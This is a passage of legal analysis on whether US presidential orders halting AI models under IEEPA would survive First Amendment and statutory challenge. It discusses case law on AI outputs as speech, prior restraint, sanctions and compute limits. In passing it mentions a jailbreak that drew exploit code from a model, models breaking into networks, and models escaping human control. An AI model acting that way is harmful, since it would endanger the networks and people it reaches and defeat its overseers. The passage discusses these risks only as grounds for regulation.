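Austin and Levy (2025) propose a stricter test, "speech certainty," under which people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it. An AI company does not know what its model is telling millions of users, so the outputs would not count as the company's speech under this test. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, objects to any rule of this kind, noting that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land and that no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves.

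Neither example quite answers the objection. Pollock saw the finished canvas before he exhibited it, whereas an AI company never sees most of its model's answers. A library's books have authors of their own, so their protection does not depend on whether the librarian knows what they say.

Barthold's main argument for the company is that it acts as an editor. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. A majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Barthold acknowledges that the result did not strictly require this statement, but the justices included it to guide the lower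 courts.

Barthold argues that an AI developer makes similar choices when it selects training data, sets training goals and decides what the model should refuse to do. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, critics blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the system. Barthold also cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court upheld Boston parade organisers' right to exclude a gay and lesbian group. The organisers had let almost everyone else march and had not edited their messages, but putting on the parade was still expression.

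Developers have since strengthened this argument by writing down what they want their models to value. Barthold refers to the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Such a document makes it harder to argue that the company has no message and brings the model closer to the directed systems that Atkinson and colleagues would protect. But it probably doesn't make every answer Claude gives about rootworms Anthropic's own speech.

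The editorial argument is weakest for the answers that most worry governments. Anthropic had tried to prevent Fable from producing the exploit code that the jailbreak drew out, so it can hardly call that code its editorial choice. The company could still object that the order also stopped all the harmless answers.

*Moody* also leaves the status of AI outputs unsettled. The majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. A chatbot's developer does apply standards, but the user's prompt determines most of what an answer contains. A company that claims every answer as its own speech will also find it harder to deny responsibility for a defamatory one.

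### *Garcia* and the rulings that followed Justice Barrett

Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but also wrote a separate concurrence. In it she raised, but did not answer, the question of whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves it to a large language model to decide which posts are hateful and remove them.

Less than a year later, her question influenced a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The boy had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He asked what would happen if he came home to her right away, the chatbot urged him to, and he took his own life. His mother sued Character.AI in Florida. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the public has a right to receive ideas from AI whether or not anyone has a right to speak through it.

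In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Conway declined to treat chatbot outputs as speech at that stage of the case, but she did not rule that they are unprotected. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she drew on Barrett's concurrence to doubt that a human had made an expressive choice. She also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, which would help an AI provider challenging a halt order.

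The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked to file a brief supporting an immediate appeal. FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if AI outputs were unprotected, officials would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The case later settled.

*Garcia* therefore helps the government only modestly. It is one trial judge's preliminary view, and Conway was partly criticising how the company argued its case. The case also involved a mother seeking damages for a specific death, which differs from an official shutting off a service for everyone in advance.

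The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) may matter more to an AI company, although it was about social media. Barthold says that it and a North Carolina ruling against TikTok both relied on Barrett's concurrence, and he criticises both courts for treating her questions as answers. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial judges in California, so an AI company that sues there should expect judges to ask which people made which choices about its model's answers.

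### The right to receive information

A First Amendment claim based on readers' rights does not require identifying a speaker. In the early 1960s, the Post Office held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont objected to returning a card to get his copy of the *Peking Review*, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which concerned a man who kept obscene films at home, the Court said that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas".

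Barthold concludes that people have the same right to read what a chatbot writes as what a person writes, because the source of the information doesn't matter. CDT had made much the same argument in its 2024 comments.

Salib agrees that users have rights as listeners but considers those rights much weaker than a speaker's. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak and the government denied him entry. The Supreme Court recognised that the Americans had an interest in hearing him but upheld the exclusion because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court upheld a California rule that let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. In both cases the speaker had no right to speak in the way he wanted, so only the listener's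 interest remained, and the government won without having to meet a demanding test. Salib treats *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissenters to identify themselves.

Judges defer to officials on border control and prisons for other reasons. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, has argued that immigration explains *Kleindienst*. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court strongly protected a foreign union organiser who already lived in the United States and whom the government wanted to deport. That case shows that the speaker's status matters, but not that the setting is irrelevant. Salib's reading of *Lamont* is also hard to reconcile with the opinion, which rested on the addressee's right to receive his mail.

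The right to receive information is therefore probably stronger than Salib allows. Barthold moves too quickly from Chinese magazines to chatbots, because people wrote the magazines. He also leaves *Kleindienst* out of his list of supporting cases, calling it "a wash".

Atkinson and colleagues would give users little or no First Amendment protection. They reason that if there is no speech, there are no listeners to protect. But officials could then order every chatbot to praise the president or to refuse questions about an election, and users would have at best a weak constitutional objection. Salib's approach would at least require the government to have a genuine and legitimate reason for the order. Few judges would want to approve such an order, and readers' rights offer them the most direct way to strike it down.

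The right still needs a limit, because people can learn from almost anything, including Orin Kerr's padlock. A court could limit the right to outputs that people read, watch or listen to, which would exclude the commands that AI agents send to other computers.

Users are sometimes also speakers. A person who has a model correct the grammar in an essay is still its author, and Salib accepts that models can be tools for speech, like loudspeakers or paper. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on such tools. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, writing with Peter Henderson, would instead give the tools full protection, as courts do for the internet.

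The user's claim that an output is their own speech weakens as the model contributes more to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI agent to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, words and images. It considers whether courts could borrow from copyright law, which already addresses how much a human must contribute to a machine-made work. Under a test like that, the agent's campaign might not be anyone's speech, though an AI-corrected essay would still be its author's.

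### How the claims change with the type of access

An order against open weights would affect several groups differently. The developer has a strong right to publish the accompanying paper and source code but a doubtful right to publish the weights. Researchers who study the weights as data have better evidence that they communicate something. Ordinary users would rely on the video game comparison, and their claim would be strongest if the weights were the only way to use the model.

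If an order cuts off API access, American users have the best claim because they lose answers they wanted to read. EFF made a similar argument against the June 2026 controls on Anthropic. It said that people need access to tools such as language models to exercise freedom of expression, and that controls imposed without clear standards invite abuse. It also acknowledged that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules. The injury in the access argument is the loss of access itself, so the argument would not fail if a court decided that weights are not speech.

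An ordinary IEEPA order, however, might cut off only customers abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. A Canadian developer in Toronto could not invoke the First Amendment for himself, and American users would keep their access.

The company would then need a speech right of its own, and the dispute over who is speaking could decide the case. If Barthold is right that the answers are the company's expression, the company can object as an American author could if the government blocked her book's export. If Salib is right, the order has silenced nobody the Constitution protects. Officials drafting such an order would therefore have good reason to exempt Americans and foreigners living in the United States, who also have speech rights. In practice,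 Lutnick's June letter exempted neither group.

Restrictions on Chinese models would raise the opposite problem for the government. An American who uses a Chinese chatbot wants to read foreign material, as Lamont did. If officials banned the chatbot because it repeats Beijing's views on Taiwan, they would have to explain why Americans may receive communist propaganda by mail but not from a chatbot. A ban aimed at flaws in the software would be easier to defend, as it would be under IEEPA.

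The company's First Amendment argument is weakest for internal use. When a lab runs a model for its own purposes or trains a new one, the public receives nothing. The lab's researchers read the outputs and keep their right to discuss and publish their ideas, but a judge would probably see an order to stop the computers as regulating conduct rather than speech.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its public statements. A claim on this ground does not depend on the type of access or on whether any part of a model is speech. EFF argues that the Department of War punished Anthropic for such statements when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic publicly refused to let its models be used for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. A court blocked those sanctions while the case continued. EFF suspects that the June export controls may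 have had the same motive, and notes that the government left other models with similar hacking abilities unrestricted. If a company could prove that a halt order was retaliation, the claim would work even against an order that stopped only a training run, because the protected speech would be its executives' public statements.

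## What would the government have to prove to defend a halt order?

If a court finds that a halt order restricts protected speech, the government can still win by justifying the restriction. What the government must prove depends mainly on why officials issued the order and whether it blocks speech before publication. Courts require the least justification for a rule aimed at something other than expression, and the most for an advance ban on particular information.

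### Orders aimed at what a model does

The government would ask for intermediate scrutiny and rely on *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. *O'Brien* first requires a rule to be within the government's power. A company could argue that an IEEPA order breaching the informational-materials exception fails this requirement, because Congress gave the president no power to issue it.

Officials could easily name an important interest, such as preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids, but would find it harder to prove that the order serves it. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a dispute over which channels cable companies must carry, the lead opinion required the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them directly. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics,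 because the state had not shown that it seriously tried narrower ways to keep the entrances clear, such as prosecuting the people who blocked them. Officials who halt a model would similarly have to explain why they could not just block abusive accounts or require better safeguards.

Government lawyers might first argue that no First Amendment test applies. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a New York district attorney sued to close an adult bookshop because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that closing the shop needed no First Amendment justification, even though it would stop the sale of books there. By that logic, officials could shut a data centre that broke fire rules. But the Court made an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression, and an order that applies only to AI models could fall within it.

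### Orders based on content

Strict scrutiny applies even to an order that never mentions content if officials cannot justify the order without referring to content, as the Court explained in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about church signs.

The government would have the most difficulty proving that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court kept on hold a law against online material harmful to children, because parents could probably protect their children at least as well with filtering software. AI providers already filter their models' answers. If the government halted a whole model because of one dangerous subject, it would have to show that a filter for that subject was not good enough.

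### Bans imposed in advance

In June 1971 the Nixon administration went to court to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times v. United States*. The Court said in a joint opinion that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it.

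The nine justices also wrote nine separate opinions, so the exact test is uncertain. Justice Potter Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he could not say it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan would have required proof of a harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied on Congress's refusal to give the president power to stop such publications.

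The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had used interviews and unclassified sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his account. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article. He thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which he considered worse than wrongly curtailing the magazine's rights. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and no appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

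Officials worried about AI would prefer Warren's approach to Stewart's. They might fear that publishing a model's weights would help someone make a pathogen, but they could seldom prove that anyone would make one. Stewart's words require near certainty of harm, whereas Warren accepted less certainty because the possible disaster was so large. No later Supreme Court decision has settled whether courts may do that. A judge would be more willing to do so after seeing tests in which a model guided a novice through each step of making a pathogen than after seeing only general warnings.

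But Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which explicitly let the government seek a court order against the disclosure of nuclear secrets. IEEPA, by contrast, denies the president power over information. A challenger could therefore use Marshall's argument that Congress had considered giving the president this kind of power and refused.

Courts do not treat every order that reduces speech as a prior restraint. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply the heavy presumption against prior restraints to a court order that restricted protesters at a Florida clinic for their past conduct rather than their message. For the same reason, the presumption might not apply to an order to stop a model that was breaking into computer networks.

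### What a licensing scheme must include

A halt order might let a company continue once it has a licence. Courts require safeguards in licensing schemes because an official can suppress speech by delaying a decision. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) involved a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, that any ban before the court rules must be short, and that the court must decide promptly.

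The requirements are lighter if officials do not judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged Chicago's permit rules for large events in parks. The Court upheld the rules without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rules covered all large events, whatever their message. The city still needed clear standards for refusing a permit, and applicants needed a way to challenge a refusal in court.

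A licence that depended on a model's computing power and security would probably fall under *Thomas*, while one that depended on the information a model might provide would need the *Freedman* safeguards. If a court had found that Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted speech, the letter would have been hard to defend under either precedent because it gave no criteria for granting a licence. ECRA's limits on judicial review would not have stopped Anthropic from bringing a constitutional claim.

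### When national security was enough

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government successfully defended a law that makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups officially listed as terrorist organisations. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations.

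The government argued that the teaching was conduct and asked for the *O'Brien* test. The Court refused, because whether the teachers broke the law depended on what they said. They could talk to the party's members, but could not pass on a specific skill or specialised knowledge. The Court applied a more demanding test but upheld the law 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make it look legitimate, and he deferred to Congress and the State Department on both points. He stressed that the law still allowed people to speak independently in a group's favour.

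That decision would help the government most against people who advise a sanctioned AI developer. An American engineer who taught a listed Chinese lab how to train a model more efficiently would be passing specialised knowledge to a designated recipient. The government could not use the decision nearly as easily to stop the engineer from publishing the same method. The decision also depended on a finding by Congress that foreign terrorist groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution helps them commit more. Officials would need different evidence about an AI lab that mostly serves ordinary customers.

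The government won again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it within 270 days. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and upheld it unanimously under intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that Congress's aim of keeping the data of 170 million American users from China was unrelated to content. It also found that the law did not burden more speech than necessary, because a sale would have removed the danger and let the app continue.

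TikTok objected that Congress also wanted to prevent China from secretly manipulating what users saw, which is a concern about content. The justices replied that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. An AI halt order with mixed motives might likewise survive a First Amendment challenge if the government would have issued it for reasons unrelated to content. The same order could still violate IEEPA's informational-materials exception, since Judge Nichols held in the 2020 TikTok case that one informational goal was enough to violate it.

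The Court also allowed Congress to single out TikTok by name, because of the app's size, the data it held and its exposure to a foreign adversary. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral.

The WeChat case shows how an IEEPA ban can fail under the same test. In September 2020 the Commerce Department was about to forbid the services that kept WeChat running in the United States, where the Chinese messaging app had about 19 million users. A group of users sued, and Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, blocked the ban in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*. She thought the ban might amount to a prior restraint because the app was effectively the only way for many Chinese Americans to talk to their family and community. She also thought it would probably fail intermediate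 scrutiny, because the government had plenty of evidence about the threat from China but "scant little evidence" that banning the app for everyone would address it. The government could have barred WeChat from government devices instead.

Beeler was deciding only whether the users had raised serious questions, and President Biden revoked the order before any final ruling. But an IEEPA halt order issued in a hurry would resemble the WeChat ban more closely than the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. Congress had spent months on the TikTok law, written down its reasons and offered the company a way to comply, while the WeChat ban was an executive measure with a thin record and no such option.

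### Bans on services to the International Criminal Court

Courts have most recently tested IEEPA against the First Amendment in disputes over sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes. In February 2025 President Trump declared an emergency over the court's attempts to prosecute Americans and Israelis. His order froze the American assets of the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and forbade anyone to provide "funds, goods, or services" to him or for his benefit. The order did not mention speech, but a human rights lawyer's services consist largely of speech.

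In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), two American advocates sued in Maine after fear of penalties led them to stop helping the International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutor's office. Matthew Smith had given the office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya people of Myanmar, and Akila Radhakrishnan had advised it on sexual violence in Afghanistan. Judge Nancy Torresen blocked the government from punishing either of them for "speech-based services" to the ICC.

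Torresen did not decide whether the order was content-based, because she thought it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. She assumed that protecting Americans and Israelis from prosecution was an important interest. But the order banned all help to Khan, including help with cases unrelated to either country, and the government did not explain how advice about Myanmar harmed its interest. The government could have banned only services connected with the investigations it opposed.

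The U.S. government's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) had argued that this misunderstood how sanctions work, because cutting Khan off from every kind of service would pressure him to change course. If courts accepted that theory, the government could defend any restriction as a form of pressure, however little it had to do with the danger. Torresen contrasted the ICC order with IEEPA orders that survived because they stopped money from reaching terrorist groups. A halt order that blocks payments from a sanctioned customer would be easier to defend on that basis than one that cuts off everyone's access to a model.

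Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, went further in *Rona v. Trump* (2025), a case brought by two law professors, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis. He held that the ban was content-based and failed strict scrutiny, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman permanently enjoins executive order penalizing providing services to sanctioned persons*. The ban applied to the professors' speech only if it had "the function or purpose of benefitting" the prosecutor, so an official would have to examine what they said to know whether it was illegal. Judge Failla, who is also handling the Tornado Cash prosecution, had used the same reasoning in January 2021 to block an earlier version of the sanctions.

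An AI company could cite these rulings against a ban on "AI services" to foreigners, but it would first have to show that its model's answers are someone's protected speech. Nobody doubted that Smith and the professors were speaking when they gave advice. Furman's reasoning also depends on officials sorting helpful speech from other speech. An order closing all foreign accounts would require no sorting, so a court might treat it as content-neutral. The rulings would apply more directly if officials told a lab's staff to stop advising a foreign partner.

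### How the government used the exception as a defence

In the ICC cases, the government itself relied on IEEPA's informational-materials exception. In Maine, its lawyers argued that the sanctions could not restrict speech much, because IEEPA exempts information and the president's order had to be carried out "consistent with applicable law". They also cited OFAC's published guidance that Americans do not violate sanctions by engaging in constitutionally protected speech. They said these limits made the sanctions the least restrictive approach available.

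The ACLU (2025), the civil liberties organisation that represents Smith and Radhakrishnan, replied that the government never clearly conceded that the exception covered their work. An exception that officials will not define does little to reassure people who could face up to 20 years in prison. Torresen also noticed that the government implied it would not punish the advocates, yet claimed that an order forbidding it to punish them would damage national security.

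The defence still kept the court from deciding the statutory question. Torresen doubted that the advocates' claim under the exception was ripe, meaning ready for a judge to decide, because nothing yet showed that officials would enforce the sanctions against exempt information. Failla had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Courts relax the ripeness requirement for First Amendment claims because people may silence themselves while they wait, so Torresen decided the constitutional claim first, although courts normally start with the statute.

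Officials drafting an AI halt order could try the same approach by forbidding "AI services" except where IEEPA exempts them. A provider would then have to guess which answers count as information, and a court might find its statutory claim unripe. If the order instead named a model and required the company to switch it off, the company could show exactly what the government had stopped. The government would also struggle to argue both that the exception makes the order harmless to speech and that AI answers are not information.

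### The sanctions on Francesca Albanese

In July 2025 the administration used the same presidential order against Francesca Albanese, an Italian legal scholar who reports to the United Nations on the Palestinian territories. She had recommended that the ICC prosecute Israeli officials and investigate American companies. The UN would not let her sue, so her husband and her American daughter sued instead.

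Richard Leon, a federal trial judge in Washington, blocked the sanctions against Albanese on May 13, 2026. His opinion is attached to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). He reasoned that because she had no power over the ICC, only her speech could have provoked the sanctions, and that the government would not have sanctioned her if she had opposed the prosecutions. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and held that punishing someone for a nonbinding recommendation was not narrowly tailored.

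Leon did not reach the family's separate claim under the informational-materials exception. In *Defendants' Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), U.S. government lawyers had argued that the exception protects the movement of books, films and similar material across borders, and denied that it creates a "freestanding bar on designation" whenever someone's speech is among the reasons for sanctions. That reading is reasonable, since freezing a person's bank account does not in itself stop her reports from crossing a border. But the lawyers distinguished the 2020 TikTok ruling by saying that the restrictions in that case would have impeded the exchange of information on the platform. An order that shuts down an AI service is closer to the TikTok ban than to the sanctions on Albanese.

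The government appealed, and on June 15 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit in *Cali v. Trump* (2026) let it enforce most of the sanctions during the appeal. The panel preserved the licences that allow the family to deal with its Washington flat and care for the daughter. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Karen Henderson, reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. Leon had thought Albanese's property, her daughter and her earlier residence gave her enough connection to the United States. Katsas replied that such ties can bring constitutional protection to foreigners inside the country, but do not extend free-speech rights to what they say elsewhere.

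Applied to AI, Katsas's reasoning would mainly hurt foreign developers. A lab in Beijing could not contest a halt order by asserting its own right to speak, though Katsas acknowledged that foreigners can claim due process for property they hold in the United States. American companies and users would keep their own claims. The second half of his opinion poses a greater risk to them, because he gave great weight to the president's judgement on national security when comparing the harm to each side. Under that approach, even a company with a good legal argument might have to obey a halt order for months during an appeal.

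### Where the sanctions cases stand

Americans who work with the ICC have continued to win in the trial courts. On September 28, 2026, the Maine court refused to dismiss the advocates' case, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026). Torresen's injunction remains in force, according to the ACLU of Maine. The government answered the complaint in October, and the ACLU's *Smith v. Trump* lists no appeal among the filings through November 17. The professors' case ended in a final judgment in August 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rona v. Trump* lists it as closed.

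These orders protected only the people who had sued, so others had to bring their own cases. Two American advocacy groups sued in July 2026 (JURIST, *US advocacy organizations sue Trump administration, allege ICC sanctions violate First Amendment*, 2026). Furman has since barred the government from sanctioning two US human rights groups for working with the ICC, and cited the professors' case, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

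No appeals court has decided whether an IEEPA ban on services violates Americans' free-speech rights. The D.C. Circuit judges addressed only a foreigner's speech abroad. The trial rulings show how judges are likely to approach an AI order, but they would not bind a court in California or Washington.

### Orders that punish a company's views

An order also fails if officials issued it to punish a company for what it said. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to punish or suppress views they dislike. This rule applies even if the official could lawfully have taken the same action for a legitimate reason.

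Anthropic relied on that principle in *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), its lawsuit over the department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures while the case continued. She found that officials had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the terms on which the department wanted to use its models. The government's wide discretion over national security and procurement could not justify measures taken for an unlawful motive.

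In April, in a separate case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a designation made under another procurement law. The judges weighed the harm to each side and left the designation's legality for later, so their order does not contradict Lin's view of retaliation. It does show that a company may win temporary relief in one court and fail to get it in another.

To use this argument against a halt order, a company would need evidence of why officials issued it, such as internal documents or public attacks on the company's opinions. The government could still win by proving that it would have issued the order anyway. In June 2026 it could have pointed to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable, which gave officials a reason to act unrelated to Anthropic's opinions.

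### A compute limit compared with narrower orders

Suppose the president halts every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The limit does not depend on what any model writes. If officials justified it by the danger that very capable models will break into networks or escape human control, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

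The companies would object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. A large model might be harmless, while a smaller one might be dangerous because it was trained on a stronger model's answers. Intermediate scrutiny allows some imprecision, but Torresen rejected the ICC order because it covered so much that was unrelated to the government's aim. Officials would need evidence that dangerous abilities tend to appear above the computing limit, and they could strengthen their case by exempting models that pass a safety test.

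A limit that affects only a few companies would also be harder to defend. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on ink and paper. The law exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed the tax in 1974, and the Court feared that officials could use such a tax to threaten a small group of publishers. AI labs could raise the same concern. The government would answer with *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court allowed different treatment because of a particular company's characteristics. Scale is a more convincing reason to single out some AI models than some newspapers, because using more ink does not make a newspaper more dangerous.

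A temporary limit with published evidence, a safety exemption and a fixed date for review would probably survive. Under the same test, an indefinite halt supported only by general warnings about AI probably would not. Americans could keep using older and smaller models, which would help the government distinguish the WeChat case, but those models would not fully replace the ones they had lost.

A judge would be more suspicious of an order that named one company. The government could still defend it with specific evidence, as it did against TikTok, but would have to explain why it left rivals with similar models alone. In the video game case, the Supreme Court warned that leaving comparable dangers unregulated suggests that officials are really targeting a speaker or a viewpoint. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic would also help a challenger, because Lutnick withdrew them after the company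 trained a new safety filter. This suggests that the government could have required a better filter from the start. Officials could reply that Anthropic fixed the problem so quickly only because they had restricted its models.

An order halting any model that will discuss nerve agents would be content-based. The government has a compelling interest in preventing chemical attacks, but the order would also stop a model from explaining the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo to a history student. A rule against giving working instructions would have a much better chance of being upheld, particularly if it required providers to block those answers but let them keep the model running. Under IEEPA, either version would also conflict with the informational-materials exception, because officials would be openly trying to control information.

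These differences give officials a reason to write a general compute limit even when they are worried about one company or one subject. A court could look beyond the order's wording to why officials wrote it. If they had set the limit just below the size of one company's newest model and discussed only that company in internal memos, the court would probably treat the order as if it named the company.

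## Which parts of AI work could a halt order lawfully target?

Suppose the president declares an emergency over foreign governments' theft and misuse of advanced American AI models, and signs an IEEPA order with six clauses. The first forbids American labs to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train any model. The second cuts off the chips and cloud computing that such training needs. The third bars foreign investors, customers and staff from the labs, and the fourth ends API access abroad. The last two forbid the labs to publish model weights or research. A court could uphold some of these clauses and strike down others.

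### Training moves no information across a border

Training is a computation inside a data centre. If the lab, its computers and its training text are all in the United States, the lab imports and exports nothing during training, so the informational-materials exception, which protects only imports and exports, would not apply. The weights would also fail OFAC's "fully created" rule because they are still unfinished.

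Parts of a training run can cross a border. A lab that buys a foreign publisher's archive to train on is importing information, and IEEPA gives the president no power to stop that purchase. A lab that splits a run between Virginia and Norway sends partly trained weights back and forth, and could claim that these are information too, though the claim is weak because the weights are unfinished. Officials could avoid both disputes by restricting only the computation.

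The exception therefore gives a lab little protection against the first clause. The lab's better defence is that IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

### Finding a foreign interest in an American training run

If a lab trains a model for its own use, on its own chips, with money from American investors, no foreigner has an interest in any of it. IEEPA's separate power over foreign exchange, in *50 U.S.C. § 1702*, doesn't depend on a foreign interest, but it would not help the government because a lab that pays American suppliers in dollars exchanges no currency. Even a war would not remove the foreign-interest requirement, because the Trading with the Enemy Act, also in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, uses the same words about foreign interests.

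Few large labs are purely American, and IEEPA's phrase "any interest" is broad. OFAC defines property to include liens, contracts, services and "present, future, or contingent" interests. A foreign bank that lent money for a data centre and holds a lien on the chips has an interest in those chips. A foreign company that has paid in advance for the finished model might have a contingent interest in it.

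Courts have also looked beyond legal title. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit refused to lift a freeze on the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, which had argued that it was an American corporation and owned its own money. The judges held that IEEPA covered the money because the charity spent it to benefit people abroad. A lab would be in a similar position if it trained a model on behalf of a foreign client, but not if it trained one for itself.

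Foreign shareholders give the government a weaker argument, because a shareholder owns part of the company rather than its computers. OFAC treats sanctioned owners as having an interest in everything a company owns once they hold half of it or more. Halting a whole lab because a foreign fund held 5% of its shares would go far beyond that practice. Government lawyers could reply that the 50% rule is only a policy, while the statute covers "any" interest. But that reading would bring almost every large listed American company under IEEPA, and the judges who refused to read "regulate" broadly in the 2026 tariff case would probably not accept it.

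The order must also deal with the threat the president declared. If that threat is Chinese theft of American models, a Norwegian pension fund's shares in the developer would give a foreigner an interest in the training run, but they wouldn't connect the run to the theft. Officials might answer that thieves want every advanced model, so making fewer models would reduce theft, but that reasoning would let the president stop Americans from making anything foreigners might want to steal.

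A lab could reduce its exposure by buying out foreign lenders and partners before an order took effect. After that, the purchase would itself be a dealing in a foreigner's property and might need a licence.

The first clause, which covers every American lab regardless of foreign ties, would probably exceed the president's power if officials applied it to a purely domestic training run. A narrower clause covering only training that foreigners commission, own or carry out on rented American computers would be much legally safer for the government.

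### Is training the making of speech?

A lab could also argue that Americans have a constitutional right to read what a model writes, and that stopping training would infringe that right because the lab cannot make the model without training it. The lab could compare this to taking ink away from a newspaper and cite *Minneapolis Star*, the 1983 case about Minnesota's tax on ink and paper.

Minnesota exempted periodicals from its sales and use taxes until 1971, when it began to tax their ink and paper. It taxed no other components of goods for retail sale this way. In 1974 the Star Tribune paid $608,634 of the $893,355 that the tax raised. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state needs an overriding reason to single out the press, or a few members of it, and that raising revenue was not enough because Minnesota could tax businesses generally. The Court did not accuse the legislators of wanting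 to censor anyone. The state argued that the newspaper paid no more than it would have under the ordinary sales tax, but the justices declined to decide whether that was true because they saw the special treatment itself as a threat.

Under the decision, a lab could argue that the order burdens speech even though it mentions only machines, because a model needs computing power as much as a newspaper needs ink. The lab also would not have to prove that officials meant to silence it.

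But a newspaper uses ink to print words that journalists have already written. A training run produces weights rather than anything for people to read, and it is doubtful that weights are speech. The Supreme Court also left room for treating the press differently when some special characteristic of the press justifies it. The government could argue that large models have a special characteristic because, unlike newspapers, they can operate other computers.

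Officials could strengthen their position by writing a broader rule. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas sales tax that applied to cable television but not newspapers, because the tax covered goods of all kinds and many services. A limit on the electricity that any large data centre may use would be similarly broad, even if it affected AI labs most. A cap of 10^26 operations, though worded to cover everyone, would apply almost only to AI labs, because hardly anyone else performs a calculation of that size.

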